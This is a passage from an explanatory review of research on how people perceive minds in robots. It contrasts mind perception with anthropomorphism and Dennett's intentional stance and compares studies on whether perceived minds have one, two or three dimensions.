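# Mind Perception in Robots, and How It Differs from Anthropomorphism and the Intentional Stance

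## What does it mean to perceive a mind in a robot?

Mind perception is the judgment that something can think, plan, sense or feel. People make this judgment about one another constantly, and they extend it to animals, gods, companies and gadgets. Psychologists have studied it under that name since the 2000s. Researchers in human-robot interaction began studying it because people often respond socially to machines that move and talk. Psychologists can study whether people perceive a mind in a robot without settling whether any robot has one.

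*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot, NAO, that plays the Tower of Hanoi with a person. In this puzzle, players move a stack of disks from one of three poles to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The person and robot take turns, but the disks are too large for NAO to pick up, so it tells the person which move to make for it. The researchers wrote two versions of its behavior. In the sociable version, NAO waves, nods, scratches its head as if thinking, looks back and forth between the player and the game, and says that it really enjoys playing. In the plain version, it looks only at the game and tells the player that they are the 27th person to play.

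Suppose someone has just finished a game with the sociable NAO robot and is asked whether the robot seems human, whether they predicted its next move from what it wanted, and whether it could be disappointed. The player can answer yes to any one of these questions and no to the other two, though people don't usually distinguish them in ordinary conversation.

### What the three questions ask about

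Whether NAO seems human is a question about anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, mental or otherwise, to something that is not human. A player might say NAO seems human because it has a head and two arms, or because its wave looked friendly, without having formed any view about what goes on inside it. Anthropomorphism is easy to confuse with human-likeness, which is how closely a robot resembles a person in looks, voice or movement. Human-likeness is a property of the robot, and an engineer can increase it with a better face or a smoother arm. Because anthropomorphism is something the player does, two players facing the same NAO may do it to very different degrees.

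The question about the next move concerns the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The player reasons that NAO wants the tower finished and believes the smallest disk is in the way, so it will ask for that disk to be moved. The stance also treats the thing as rational, and the player's prediction depends on assuming that NAO chooses sensible means to its ends. Datteri (2026) thinks research on robots has neglected this assumption of rationality.

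For machines, the usual alternative to the intentional stance is the design stance, which means predicting behavior from what a thing was built or programmed to do. *Seeing Minds in Others* (2016) gives the example of a machine designed to select objects on a production line. Dennett also described a physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and suits a falling disk better than a robot. With NAO, the intentional and design stances work equally well. Its camera picks out the disks by color, and a program then searches the possible moves for the shortest solution. "It wants to finish quickly" and "the program will output the next step of the shortest solution" lead to the same prediction, so we can't tell from a correct guess which stance the player took.

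Mind perception, in the strict sense, is judging which mental capacities an entity has and to what degree. Asking whether NAO could be disappointed calls for this kind of judgment, while asking whether it is disappointed concerns its current state. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) separates the question of whether something has a mind from the question of what state that mind is in. It notes that most research had studied how people read particular states, under the names "theory of mind" and "mentalizing". The capacity question comes first logically, since a player who thinks NAO is disappointed must already think it capable of disappointment.

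Waytz and colleagues sort the capacities into those to "do" and those to "feel". The first group, called agency, includes the perceived capacities to plan, remember and exercise self-control. The second, called experience, includes the perceived capacities to feel pain, hunger, fear, joy and disappointment. A player could easily say that NAO can plan four moves ahead but can't feel disappointed. Psychologists disagree about whether two categories are enough, but most research on robots starts from these two.

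### Capacities and verdicts

The player has not yet been asked directly whether NAO has a mind. Answering yes or no would be mind ascription, which Koban and Banks (2023) distinguish from mind perception in *It feels, therefore it is*. In their account, mind perception means noticing a robot's capacities, whereas mind ascription means deciding what status to give it. They measured the two differently. Participants rated a humanoid robot on twenty capacities, such as "feeling happy" and "telling right from wrong", each on a seven-point scale, and then answered one yes-or-no question about whether it had a mind.

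People's judgments of a robot's capacities need not match their judgment of whether it has a mind. Koban and Banks point out that people can deny a robot the status of a minded being for reasons other than its capacities, such as its origin, its unnaturalness or its lack of a soul. Someone could credit NAO with memory, planning and even a little pleasure and still say it has no mind because it was made in a factory. The opposite mismatch is also possible. Koban and Banks cite accounts of soldiers who gave military funerals to helper robots with very limited abilities.

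Which format is better depends partly on whether having a mind comes in degrees. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) note in favor of yes-or-no items that a graded scale treats mind as a quantity, an assumption they call dubious. They also note that yes-or-no items leave no room for people who are unsure. The objection to graded scales applies more to ratings of how much mind a robot has than to ratings of separate capacities, because one machine can plausibly remember more than another without anyone supposing that it has more of a mind.

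So far, every question to the player has been an explicit measure, meaning a direct question about the robot's mind. With implicit measures, researchers infer the player's judgment from their predictions, reaction times, brain activity or explanations of the robot's moves. Framing is what people are told about a robot before they see or meet it, such as a written description that makes NAO sound thoughtful or mechanical. In ethics, a moral agent can be held responsible for wrongdoing, and a moral patient can be wronged. According to Waytz and colleagues, responsibility follows perceived agency, and rights follow perceived experience. So the player may blame NAO if they think it planned to mislead, and may feel unkind walking off mid-game if they think it can be disappointed.

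### The problem of other minds

Whatever the player answers, the answer is inferred from a gesture and a sentence, neither of which is a mental state. People infer each other's mental states in much the same way, which raises what philosophers call the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone knows that other beings have thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* entry traces one version of the problem to an asymmetry. People mostly know their own thoughts directly, without evidence, but they learn about anyone else's through behavior. Telepathy would not help because, as the philosopher A. J. Ayer argued, a person who came to have someone else's feeling would then have it as their own.

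Machines came up early in this discussion, when Descartes looked at people in the street below and asked whether he saw more than hats and coats that "could conceal automatic machines" (Avramides, 2023, *Notes to Other Minds*).

John Stuart Mill gave the traditional reply in 1865, an argument from analogy. He reasoned that other people have bodies like mine, and in my own case a body comes before feelings. They also show the "outward signs" that my feelings cause, so they probably have feelings too. Critics objected that the argument generalizes from a single case and that nobody could check its conclusion. Many philosophers now prefer an argument from best explanation. On this view, nobody sees minds or electrons, but supposing that they exist explains the observations better than any rival hypothesis does.

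Both arguments are weaker for NAO. It has a head and arms, but not the kind of body that Mill knew from his own experience to come with feelings. It does show outward signs, such as scratching its head, but the researchers made that animation and set the points in the game at which the software plays it. The gesture can therefore be explained without appeal to feelings, which is seldom true when a friend scratches their head. Koban and Banks argue more generally that if people can judge minds only by behavior, a mere display of the right behavior can mislead them.

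The Encyclopedia entry distinguishes a "thin" problem, the everyday one of being wrong about what somebody thinks or feels, from a "thick" one, the radical doubt whether anyone else has a mind at all. Between people, only the thin problem has practical weight, since hardly anyone playing cards wonders whether the other players are automata. With a robot at the table, the thick problem becomes practical, and whether the robot has a mind is the first thing a player might reasonably ask.

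Some philosophers instead hold that people perceive other minds much as they perceive objects, without inference. Followers of Wittgenstein have argued that behavior is a criterion of mind, not a symptom of something hidden. The term "mind perception" does not settle whether inference is involved, because psychologists use "perception" loosely for judgments that can be wrong, as in perceiving a stranger as trustworthy.

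### What people perceive, what they believe, and what is there

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) go further. They argue that even self-report and measures of brain activity leave other minds inaccessible, and conclude that the existence of other minds "is a matter of perception". They use the hard cases of a fetus, a patient in a persistent vegetative state, and the computer Watson. Taken literally, their conclusion would mean that NAO had a mind when one player perceived one and lacked a mind when a more skeptical player did not. A weaker reading fits their evidence better, namely that people have access to other minds only through perception, so perception governs how they treat one another and everything else.

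The phrase "perceive a mind" cannot be taken literally, because people can fail to perceive a mind that exists and can presumably also perceive one that doesn't. Waytz and colleagues recount the case of Standing Bear, a Native American who sued the US government in 1879 to be recognized as a person and had to persuade the court that he had a mind. He said of his hand, "If I pierce it, I shall feel pain", and his capacity for pain did not depend on what the court perceived. Wallkötter and colleagues worry that a mismatch between the mind people see in a robot and its true capabilities could spoil the interaction.

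People's beliefs about whether a robot has a mind are distinct from both their perception of a mind in it and whether it has one. A player may say that NAO "wants" the small disk moved without believing that it has wants. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people can likewise describe a clock or a car as having its own agenda while understanding that real mental states might need a brain. Datteri (2025) reads Dennett as holding that ascribing beliefs and desires to a robot does not imply thinking that they really exist. Datteri adds that few studies in human-robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think robots' minds are real.

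Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues have since asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults whether robots have genuine thoughts and intentions. About 71 percent said that today's robots lack them, 24 percent said they did not know, and 4.5 percent (three people) said that robots have them. When asked about robots in principle, including future ones, only about 52 percent denied it, and the share who thought it possible rose to 18 percent. This was a small pilot with a convenience sample, and it did not ask about feelings. Still, people who talk about what a robot wants may well be among the 71 percent, so their choice of words may not show that they think it has genuine thoughts and intentions.

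### Robots, and things that are not quite robots

A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them, such as NAO or a factory arm with a camera. Koban and Banks define a social robot more narrowly as an embodied entity that simulates social processes and follows the norms of its surroundings. Chatbots and animated characters on a screen have no physical body, so findings about them should be labeled as findings about chatbots or virtual agents until someone repeats them with a robot. For example, earlier research had shown that people see more mind in a virtual agent when told that a human controls it, but Wallkötter and colleagues did not assume that the effect would carry over to embodied robots.

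Evidence from chatbots can still suggest what to look for in robots. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), participants rated a large language model about 59 on average for traits related to intelligence, such as memory and deciding, and about 12 on the same scale for traits related to experience, such as happiness and hope. These ratings suggest that people can see a machine as intelligent but almost entirely without feelings. Studies of robots would need to test whether a body that has a face and can wave narrows that gap.

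Photographs and films of robots fall in between, because the machine is real but the person judging it is not in the room with it. Much of the research relies on them because they are cheap to show to many people.

### A crowded vocabulary

In 2020, Wallkötter and colleagues called mind perception "understudied" in human-robot interaction compared with anthropomorphism and the intentional stance. Researchers had already studied robots' apparent minds, but under other names, with other questions, and often as one part of how human a robot seems.

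Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies from psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. They found that researchers used diverse terms, but largely in the same way. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to combine the studies' results. It helps less in deciding whether seeing a robot as human, predicting its behavior from its goals and crediting it with feelings are one process or several, because researchers who use the terms interchangeably have seldom designed studies to tell the processes apart. Koban and Banks reject mental state attribution as an umbrella term, arguing that mind perception and mind ascription are not just other names for it.

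Terminology is even less consistent in research on how people understand one another. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) write that a single term often covers different constructs, while several terms cover the same one. They asked a panel of experts to agree on a lexicon. Ninety percent accepted "mentalizing" as the ability to attribute mental states, such as knowledge, intentions and emotions, to oneself and others. Eighty percent accepted a narrower sense for "theory of mind", the use of folk psychological knowledge to think about mental states, which makes it one way of mentalizing among several. The panel did not agree unanimously on any definition. The lexicon has no entry for mind perception, anthropomorphism or the intentional stance, so its standard terms cover the ability to attribute mental states but not the prior judgment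 about which things have them.

In a 2022 review, Thellman and colleagues report that people's tendency to attribute mental states to robots depends on the person's age and motivation, and on the robot's behavior, appearance and identity. They also report that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. This pattern appears to depend on whether the machine interacts socially, as NAO does when it waves or scratches its head. Some findings conflict, which the reviewers attribute to the kind of evidence used, since what people report about a robot's mind does not always match what their non-verbal behavior or brain activity suggests.

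## How many dimensions does a perceived mind have, and where do robots fall?

The division of mental capacities into agency and experience comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Gray, Gray and Wegner, psychologists then at Harvard. They asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters: a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a woman who had died, God, the respondent, and Kismet, a robot consisting of a mechanical head with a movable face. Respondents read that Kismet belonged to a new class of "sociable" robots and could pick up social signals by sight and sound, then reply with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

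Each survey covered a single question, such as which character is more capable of feeling hungry. Respondents compared the characters in all 78 possible pairs, rating each pair on a five-point scale that ran from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more" for the other. Eighteen surveys asked about mental capacities, and six asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. People completed 2,399 surveys, an average of about 100 per question.

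Gray and colleagues then averaged the answers. Each character appeared in 12 of the 78 pairs, so the hunger survey gave each one a mean hunger score relative to the others. The 13 characters and 18 capacities made a table of 234 mean scores. The two dimensions come from that table, so the large number of surveys makes each score more precise but adds no rows.

### From 18 capacities to two dimensions

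Many columns of the table resemble one another. A character with a high score for pain usually has a high score for fear too, so anyone who knew the pain column could guess most of the fear column. Principal components analysis uses this overlap to replace the many columns with a few new ones, called components, each of which is a weighted sum of the originals. The weights of the first component are set so that it captures as much as possible of the difference between characters. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, while being uncorrelated with the first. Further components follow in the same way until nothing is left.

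The procedure first rescales every column so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, equals 1. The 18 columns therefore have a total variance of 18, and a component's eigenvalue is the amount of that total it accounts for. The first component had an eigenvalue of 15.85, or 88 percent of the total, and the second had an eigenvalue of 1.46, or 8 percent. The other components together accounted for the remaining 0.69, less than the variance of a single column.

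Raw components are often hard to name, so researchers usually rotate them. If the characters are plotted as points on a flat map, rotation turns the axes and leaves the points in place. Gray and colleagues used varimax, a common method that turns the axes until each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. They named the two rotated axes experience and agency. The table below gives some of the loadings, which are the correlations between each capacity and each dimension.

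| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Hunger falls almost entirely under experience and self-control almost entirely under agency, but consciousness counts as an experience item by a margin of only 0.02, and thought counts as an agency item by 0.05. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, cites these borderline items as a reason to doubt the two-dimensional scheme. He also finds the agency items too varied, since memory, morality and recognizing emotions are not obviously capacities for doing things.

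Rotation also changes how the variance divides between the components. Gray and colleagues reported that experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance and agency for 8 percent, and later papers have repeated these figures, but they belong to the components before rotation. Summing the squared loadings in each column of the published table gives about 8.7 units for experience and 8.6 for agency, so the two named dimensions account for almost equal shares of the variance. Every capacity contributes to the component with 88 percent, which is closer to how much mind a character has overall.

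Gray and colleagues also compared the two dimensions with the personal judgments. In one survey, respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, these judgments correlated .82 with agency and .22 with experience. In another, respondents judged which character it would be more painful to harm, and their answers correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency. Much later work on blame and moral concern for robots builds on this pattern. With only 13 data points, a correlation has to reach about .55 to pass the usual test of significance, so the true values of the two smaller correlations could easily be zero. The correlations are also between averages, so they do not show that a person who sees unusual agency in Kismet would be unusually keen to punish it.

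### What a table of averages leaves out

The main objection comes from Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They dispute what the result means, not the result itself. They repeated the survey with 248 people and found two very similar dimensions, though four borderline capacities (pride, embarrassment, personality and rage) moved from one dimension to the other. But in each 2007 survey, people judged different characters on a single capacity, so nobody had to consider how joy relates to pain. If one group ranks the characters for joy, another ranks them for pain, and the rankings match, then people credit the same characters with both. It doesn't follow that anyone thinks of joy and pain as the same sort of capacity. Similarly, animals with hearts nearly always have kidneys, but few people would conclude that pumping blood and filtering it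 are the same job.

The 2007 analysis also has a statistical problem. Principal components analysis normally calls for many more rows than columns, but the 2007 table had 13 rows and 18 columns. Weisman, Dweck and Markman wrote in an earlier paper, *Varieties of experience* (2016), that such a table would not be expected to yield much more than one dimension.

So they instead gave each person one character and 40 capacities to rate, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). They began with a beetle and a robot (a photograph of Sony's small humanoid Qrio) because people disagree about both, whereas almost everyone gives a human adult full marks on everything, which leaves nothing to analyze. Each row of the new table was one person's ratings, so the analysis could show which capacities people grant or withhold together. The first study had 405 participants, and the second repeated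 it with 406. In the third, 400 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult.

All four studies produced three factors, which Weisman and colleagues call body, heart and mind. Body covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and accounted for 35 to 40 percent of the variance after rotation. Heart covers pride, guilt and embarrassment, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong, and accounted for 26 to 31 percent. Mind covers seeing, hearing, remembering, recognizing someone and working toward a goal, and accounted for 16 to 20 percent. Agency did not appear as a factor. Most of its original items fell under heart or mind, but free will, to the researchers' surprise, fell under body. They suspect that people understand "free will" as the power to move without being pushed.

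To test whether the longer list explained the difference, Weisman and colleagues put all 40 capacities into the 2007 format and had 549 new participants compare characters in pairs. They found two dimensions again, so the task matters more than the list. Comparing characters produces something like agency and experience, while comparing capacities produces body, heart and mind. Weisman and colleagues think people may use both schemes for different purposes, one to sort beings and the other to make sense of a particular mind.

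The researchers' own design is partly open to the objection they raise against the 2007 survey. Because the analysis pools ratings of a beetle and a robot, some of what it finds is the difference between beetles and robots. "Doing computations" had a loading of −.73 on the body factor in the first study, which makes sense if the factor partly separates the living thing from the machine. The researchers acknowledge in the 2016 paper that judgments about whether the target was alive may have played an especially large role. When they analyzed the beetle and the robot separately, the most reliable result was a narrower distinction between emotions and perception. They consider separate analyses flawed because these can only reveal divisions on which people disagree about that one target, but the result is still useful for anyone interested in robots specifically.

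### Three dimensions, with different borders

Malle independently found three dimensions using different items. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, among them a rabbit, a city council and "the most advanced robot in 2050", on 28 capacities. He calls the dimensions affect (hunger, pain, anger, joy), moral and mental regulation (shame, values, deliberating, choosing) and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering, communicating). Together they explained 67 percent of the variance. In a second study, 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities, and Malle found the same three dimensions.

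Choosing how many components to keep is always partly a judgment. A popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single column of data. With many columns, this rule keeps too many components, because even random numbers produce some accidental correlations. Malle preferred parallel analysis, which scrambles the real data hundreds of times, records the eigenvalues that appear by chance, and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues are larger. In the second study, the eigenvalue rule indicated five components and parallel analysis indicated three.

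The number of dimensions also depends on what people are asked. In his last study, Malle asked 304 people what capacities an adult, a toddler, a home robot or a military robot has, and found the usual three dimensions. He asked another 159 people what capacities they would want a home or military robot to have. Parallel analysis again suggested three components, but he could not interpret the mix of items in them, so he chose five. Affect split into negative and positive feelings, and moral capacities separated from social understanding. The split in affect makes sense for desired capacities, since a buyer might want a grateful robot but not an angry one. Still, the five-dimension result is less secure than the three-dimension one, because he chose it for interpretability.

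Malle's dimensions correspond one to one with those of Weisman and colleagues, and he mostly disputes their labels. He notes that almost half of the strongest "body" items are basic emotions, and that "heart" includes self-restraint and having thoughts. Both agree that the old agency dimension combines two separable abilities, which is the point that matters for robots. The first is handling information, such as seeing, remembering and communicating, and the second is governing oneself, such as showing restraint and knowing right from wrong. A robot can easily have plenty of the first and none of the second, and averaging the original agency items would hide this.

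When researchers use the 2007 list with robots, morality is the item that most often falls outside its original factor. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), participants rated all 18 capacities after playing a game. The analysis gave two factors close to the originals, explaining 43 and 19 percent of the variance, but morality grouped with experience instead of agency. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), the first experiment gave three factors, the third combining morality with understanding emotions. The researchers then forced the items into two factors, five for agency and 13 for experience, and a second experiment produced the two-factor version. Forcing two factors makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but a study that does this can't count as evidence that there are two.

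Studies using other methods and populations also agree only in part. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, worried that it is odd to ask whether a machine can be hungry, so they had people place each target between pairs of opposite words instead. They found dimensions of "emotion" and "intelligence" that matched experience and agency. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found the two-factor structure among 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students, but found three factors among 291 Fijians, with the extra factor concerning social relationships. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, US adults judged the minds of infants and children, and love and humor separated from distress and frustration, a division with no obvious precedent. The contrast between bodily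 sensation and thinking appeared in every factor solution the researchers examined.

People distinguish hunger and pain from memory and planning, and this is the best-supported finding in the literature. Where emotions and morals fit is less settled, and depends on the items used, the targets rated and the population surveyed.

### The case for a single dimension

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, think that mind perception has only one dimension. They were concerned that earlier studies had used few entities (13 in 2007, eight of them human) and had different people rate different things. So they assembled 40 entities in roughly equal numbers of humans, animals and everything else, including a hurricane, a court of law, a chair and Siri. Every participant rated every entity on every capacity. They ran four studies with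 37, 39, 38 and 156 undergraduates, and added three entities in the last. Participants rated one entity at a time in two of the studies and one capacity at a time in the other two.

A single component explained between 80 and 85 percent of the variance each time. The researchers also created 500 resampled versions of each dataset and applied nine methods for deciding how many components to keep. All nine supported keeping one component in two of the studies, and eight did in the others. This is very strong evidence that this particular table has one dimension.

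To keep the task manageable, however, Tzelios and colleagues used only nine capacities in the first study and six in the rest. The six were memory, self-control, morality, hunger, and either pain and desire or fear and pleasure. None of these concerns perception or a social emotion such as guilt, so a structure like body, heart and mind could not have emerged. The researchers acknowledge that more capacities might change the structure. Like Gray and colleagues, they also averaged over participants before the analysis, so their result describes how entities differ, not how people group capacities.

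A short list of capacities also makes it harder for a second dimension to qualify. In the conference abstract *Expanding the Mind Club*, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau report that forcing the data into two factors roughly reproduced agency and experience, but they judged the result unsatisfactory because the second factor had an eigenvalue below 1. An eigenvalue of 1 represents 5.6 percent of the variance with 18 capacities and 16.7 percent with six. The second component from 2007, which explained 8 percent, would have failed that test in a six-item study.

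The two camps have similar results but disagree about whether to keep a second dimension. The first component explained 88 percent of the variance in 2007, before rotation, and 80 to 85 percent in the later studies. In both cases, a healthy adult differs from a dead person mostly by having more of every mental capacity. Dropping the small remainder loses little information about a broad collection of animals, objects and people, but a great deal about a robot. A robot with moderate agency and almost no experience would land near the middle of a single scale, beside things that have a little of both. Tzelios and colleagues included Siri and Google but no robot.

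### Seeing red and feeling pain

Philosophers usually class seeing red and feeling pain together as phenomenally conscious states, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them. Many add that this is obvious to anyone who has had both. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009, final version 2010), Sytsma and Machery reasoned that if it were obvious, people without philosophical training should treat the two states alike. They tested this with a simple robot named Jimmy. Participants were willing to say that Jimmy saw red but denied that it felt pain.

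Participants in Weisman and colleagues' studies credited robots quite strongly with seeing things and sensing temperatures, which are experiences in the broad sense, but hardly at all with hunger or pain. Sytsma and Machery suggest that ordinary people tie experience to valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Seeing red is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so on their account people can accept that a robot sees red.

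The best-known reply, discussed in Sytsma's *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018), is that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience or detecting red things and responding to them, which any camera with the right software can do. Participants who meant the second would not have been attributing an experience to the robot Jimmy. But if some participants had understood the phrase one way and some the other, their answers should have clustered into two groups, and they did not. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because all the participants might have understood the phrase in the second sense.

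Other critics say that the answers reveal what people think about robots rather than how they classify experiences. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, likewise finds limitations in experiments that use robots to study the ordinary idea of experience. This directly challenges Malle's reason for using robots. Malle compares them to a projection screen, on which people's general conception of mind should show up clearly because the reality of robot minds is an open question. If the critics are right, people bring specific beliefs about machines to the task, such as that cameras see and metal doesn't feel pain. The criticism matters more for theories of consciousness than for research on robots, where people's beliefs about machines are the subject.

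A vignette about Jimmy can show that people attribute one capacity without another in one case, but it covers too few capacities for their correlations to show how many dimensions a perceived mind has.

### Where robots fall

In the 2007 survey, respondents saw the robot Kismet as having more agency than the chimpanzee but less than the five-year-old girl, and about as much experience as the dead woman. The researchers also compared respondents by nine characteristics, including age, religion and politics. Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did. This was one of 23 significant differences in 234 tests, and about 12 would be expected by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

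The most thorough recent study is *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025). They recruited 975 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and showed each person 13 entities drawn at random from a set of 26 that included 14 AI systems. Some of the AI systems had bodies, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid Sophia and a robotic puppy named Jennie. Others were software, such as ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, and Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Participants saw a picture and two sentences about each entity, then rated it from 0 to 100 on two questions each for agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency.

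| Mean rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla self-driving car, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | 95.4 |

Every AI system scored below an ant for agency, though Cicero's score was statistically indistinguishable from a toddler's and a chicken's. The systems scored even lower for experience. ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock, and even Jennie, a robotic puppy, scored far below an ant. Having a body does not by itself determine where a machine falls on the two dimensions. Of all 14 systems, Jennie scored highest for experience and lowest for agency, while Roomba scored lowest for experience and Sophia scored relatively high on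 both.

The moral ratings followed a different order. Participants held the self-driving car about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee, and well below a corporation. Cicero led on agency but ranked relatively low on moral agency. Jennie and Sophia received the most moral concern of any AI, but both ranked below an ant. Within the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did, as the 2007 correlations suggested. Contrary to the expected pattern, experience predicted moral agency about as well as agency did.

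Kismet ranked above a chimpanzee for agency in 2007, and robots ranked below an ant in 2025, but the two studies differ too much to show that people now attribute less agency to robots. Kismet's score came from pairwise comparisons with 12 characters on seven agency items, including memory and communication, which people readily attribute to machines. Ladak and colleagues asked only about making plans and exercising self-control. If Weisman and Malle are right that information handling and self-government are separate dimensions, then dropping memory and communication would lower a robot's score even if people's views of robots hadn't changed. The robots were also described differently. Kismet's description emphasized its social abilities, while Roomba's was about cleaning floors.

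Ladak and colleagues also tested whether their eight questions fit four separate constructs, and found much better support for four than for one or two. This is only weak evidence against the single-dimension view, because each construct had just two questions, and two closely worded questions, such as those on pain and pleasure, tend to form their own cluster.

Ratings from 2026 show the same gap between agency and experience, though mostly for software. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After talking with a Replika companion for 15 minutes, they rated it at 3.92 and 2.29. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans the same four agency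 and experience questions as Ladak and colleagues, but about the generative AI systems they use every day. Of these, 66 percent gave a zero for both pain and pleasure. An average hides this pattern, because a low average experience rating can come from many people who see a trace of feeling, or from a majority who see none and a minority who see quite a lot.

*Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026) combines agency and experience into one eight-item score of perceived mind. The mean score was 3.05 both before and after participants touched the robot, even though they felt closer to it afterward. The items agreed closely with one another (a reliability of about .91), which is consistent with either a single dimension or two correlated ones. The combined score can't show whether the humanoid shared Kismet's profile of moderate agency and almost no experience.

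## How does mind perception differ from anthropomorphism?

People who touched a humanoid robot felt closer to it but did not perceive more mind in it, so feeling close to a robot seems to be different from perceiving a mind in it. Whether seeing a robot as human also differs from perceiving a mind in it depends partly on the definition of anthropomorphism, and researchers use several.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the most common definition of anthropomorphism, the tendency to find "humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions, or emotions" in the behavior of nonhuman things, real or imagined. Its theory traces this tendency to people's ready knowledge of human beings and to two motives, the wish to make sense of things and the wish for company. Motivations, intentions and emotions are all mental, which helps to explain why "anthropomorphism" is so often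 used to mean mind perception. But "characteristics" covers much more, such as a baby face, a bossy voice or a stubborn streak.

Mind perception also includes judgments that are not anthropomorphism. Most of the characters in the 2007 survey were human, and people cannot anthropomorphize a human being. Dogs get hungry too, so a respondent who thought the survey's dog could feel hungry was not attributing a distinctively human trait to it. Respondents saw God as having a great deal of agency and very little experience, a combination they gave to none of the human characters.

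The word "anthropomorphism" can also imply a mistake. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, report that some scholars regard anthropomorphism as a category error that people should avoid. The term "mind perception" doesn't imply a mistake, and it covers correct judgments, such as a vet's judgment that dogs can feel pain.

### Human looks without much mind, and mind without human looks

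If mind perception differs from anthropomorphism, people should sometimes show one without the other. For example, people perceive little mind in the robot Sophia despite its lifelike face. Sophia ranked below an ant in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, even though an ant looks nothing like a person, so looks alone cannot have determined the ratings.

Złotowski (2015), in *Understanding Anthropomorphism in the Interaction Between Users and Robots*, found a similar gap when people met robots face to face. They did not attribute "human nature" traits, such as emotionality and warmth, in proportion to how human the robots looked. Psychologists use that term for the traits people deny to others when they treat them as machines. A nonlinear relationship might still exist, and the study used only a handful of robots. *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, a preprint on robots' looks and perceived minds, uses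 a much larger set of images from a database of human-like robots.

Conversely, people can perceive a mind in something that doesn't look human. In the 1940s, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an abstract film of simple moving shapes, and viewers attributed emotions, motivations and purposes to them (recounted in Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng, 2021, *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*). Later research found that moving shapes seem alive especially when they change direction unexpectedly, avoid obstacles or appear to pursue a goal. Waytz and colleagues give the example of a car that seems to have a mind of its own because it behaves unpredictably.

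This second group of cases separates mind perception from human appearance, but not from anthropomorphism. A triangle has no face, so viewers who credited it with a purpose were not responding to human looks. Under the 2007 definition, though, crediting a triangle with a purpose is itself anthropomorphism. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies that made nonhuman things seem less predictable, and it describes the result as an increase in anthropomorphism. Separating mind perception from anthropomorphism would require a case in which people credit something with a mental capacity but don't regard that capacity as humanlike.

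Złotowski's thesis contains the closest evidence. In one experiment, he varied how intelligent and how emotional a robot seemed, and only seeming emotional made it more human in people's eyes. In another, people did not anthropomorphize a robot more when it seemed to act intentionally. Intelligence and intention belong mostly to agency, and people already expect a machine to calculate and pursue goals. They may therefore attribute agency to a robot without finding it more human, whereas attributing feelings to it usually makes it seem more human. If that is right, anthropomorphism overlaps more with perceived experience than with perceived agency.

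### When anthropomorphism means seeing a mind

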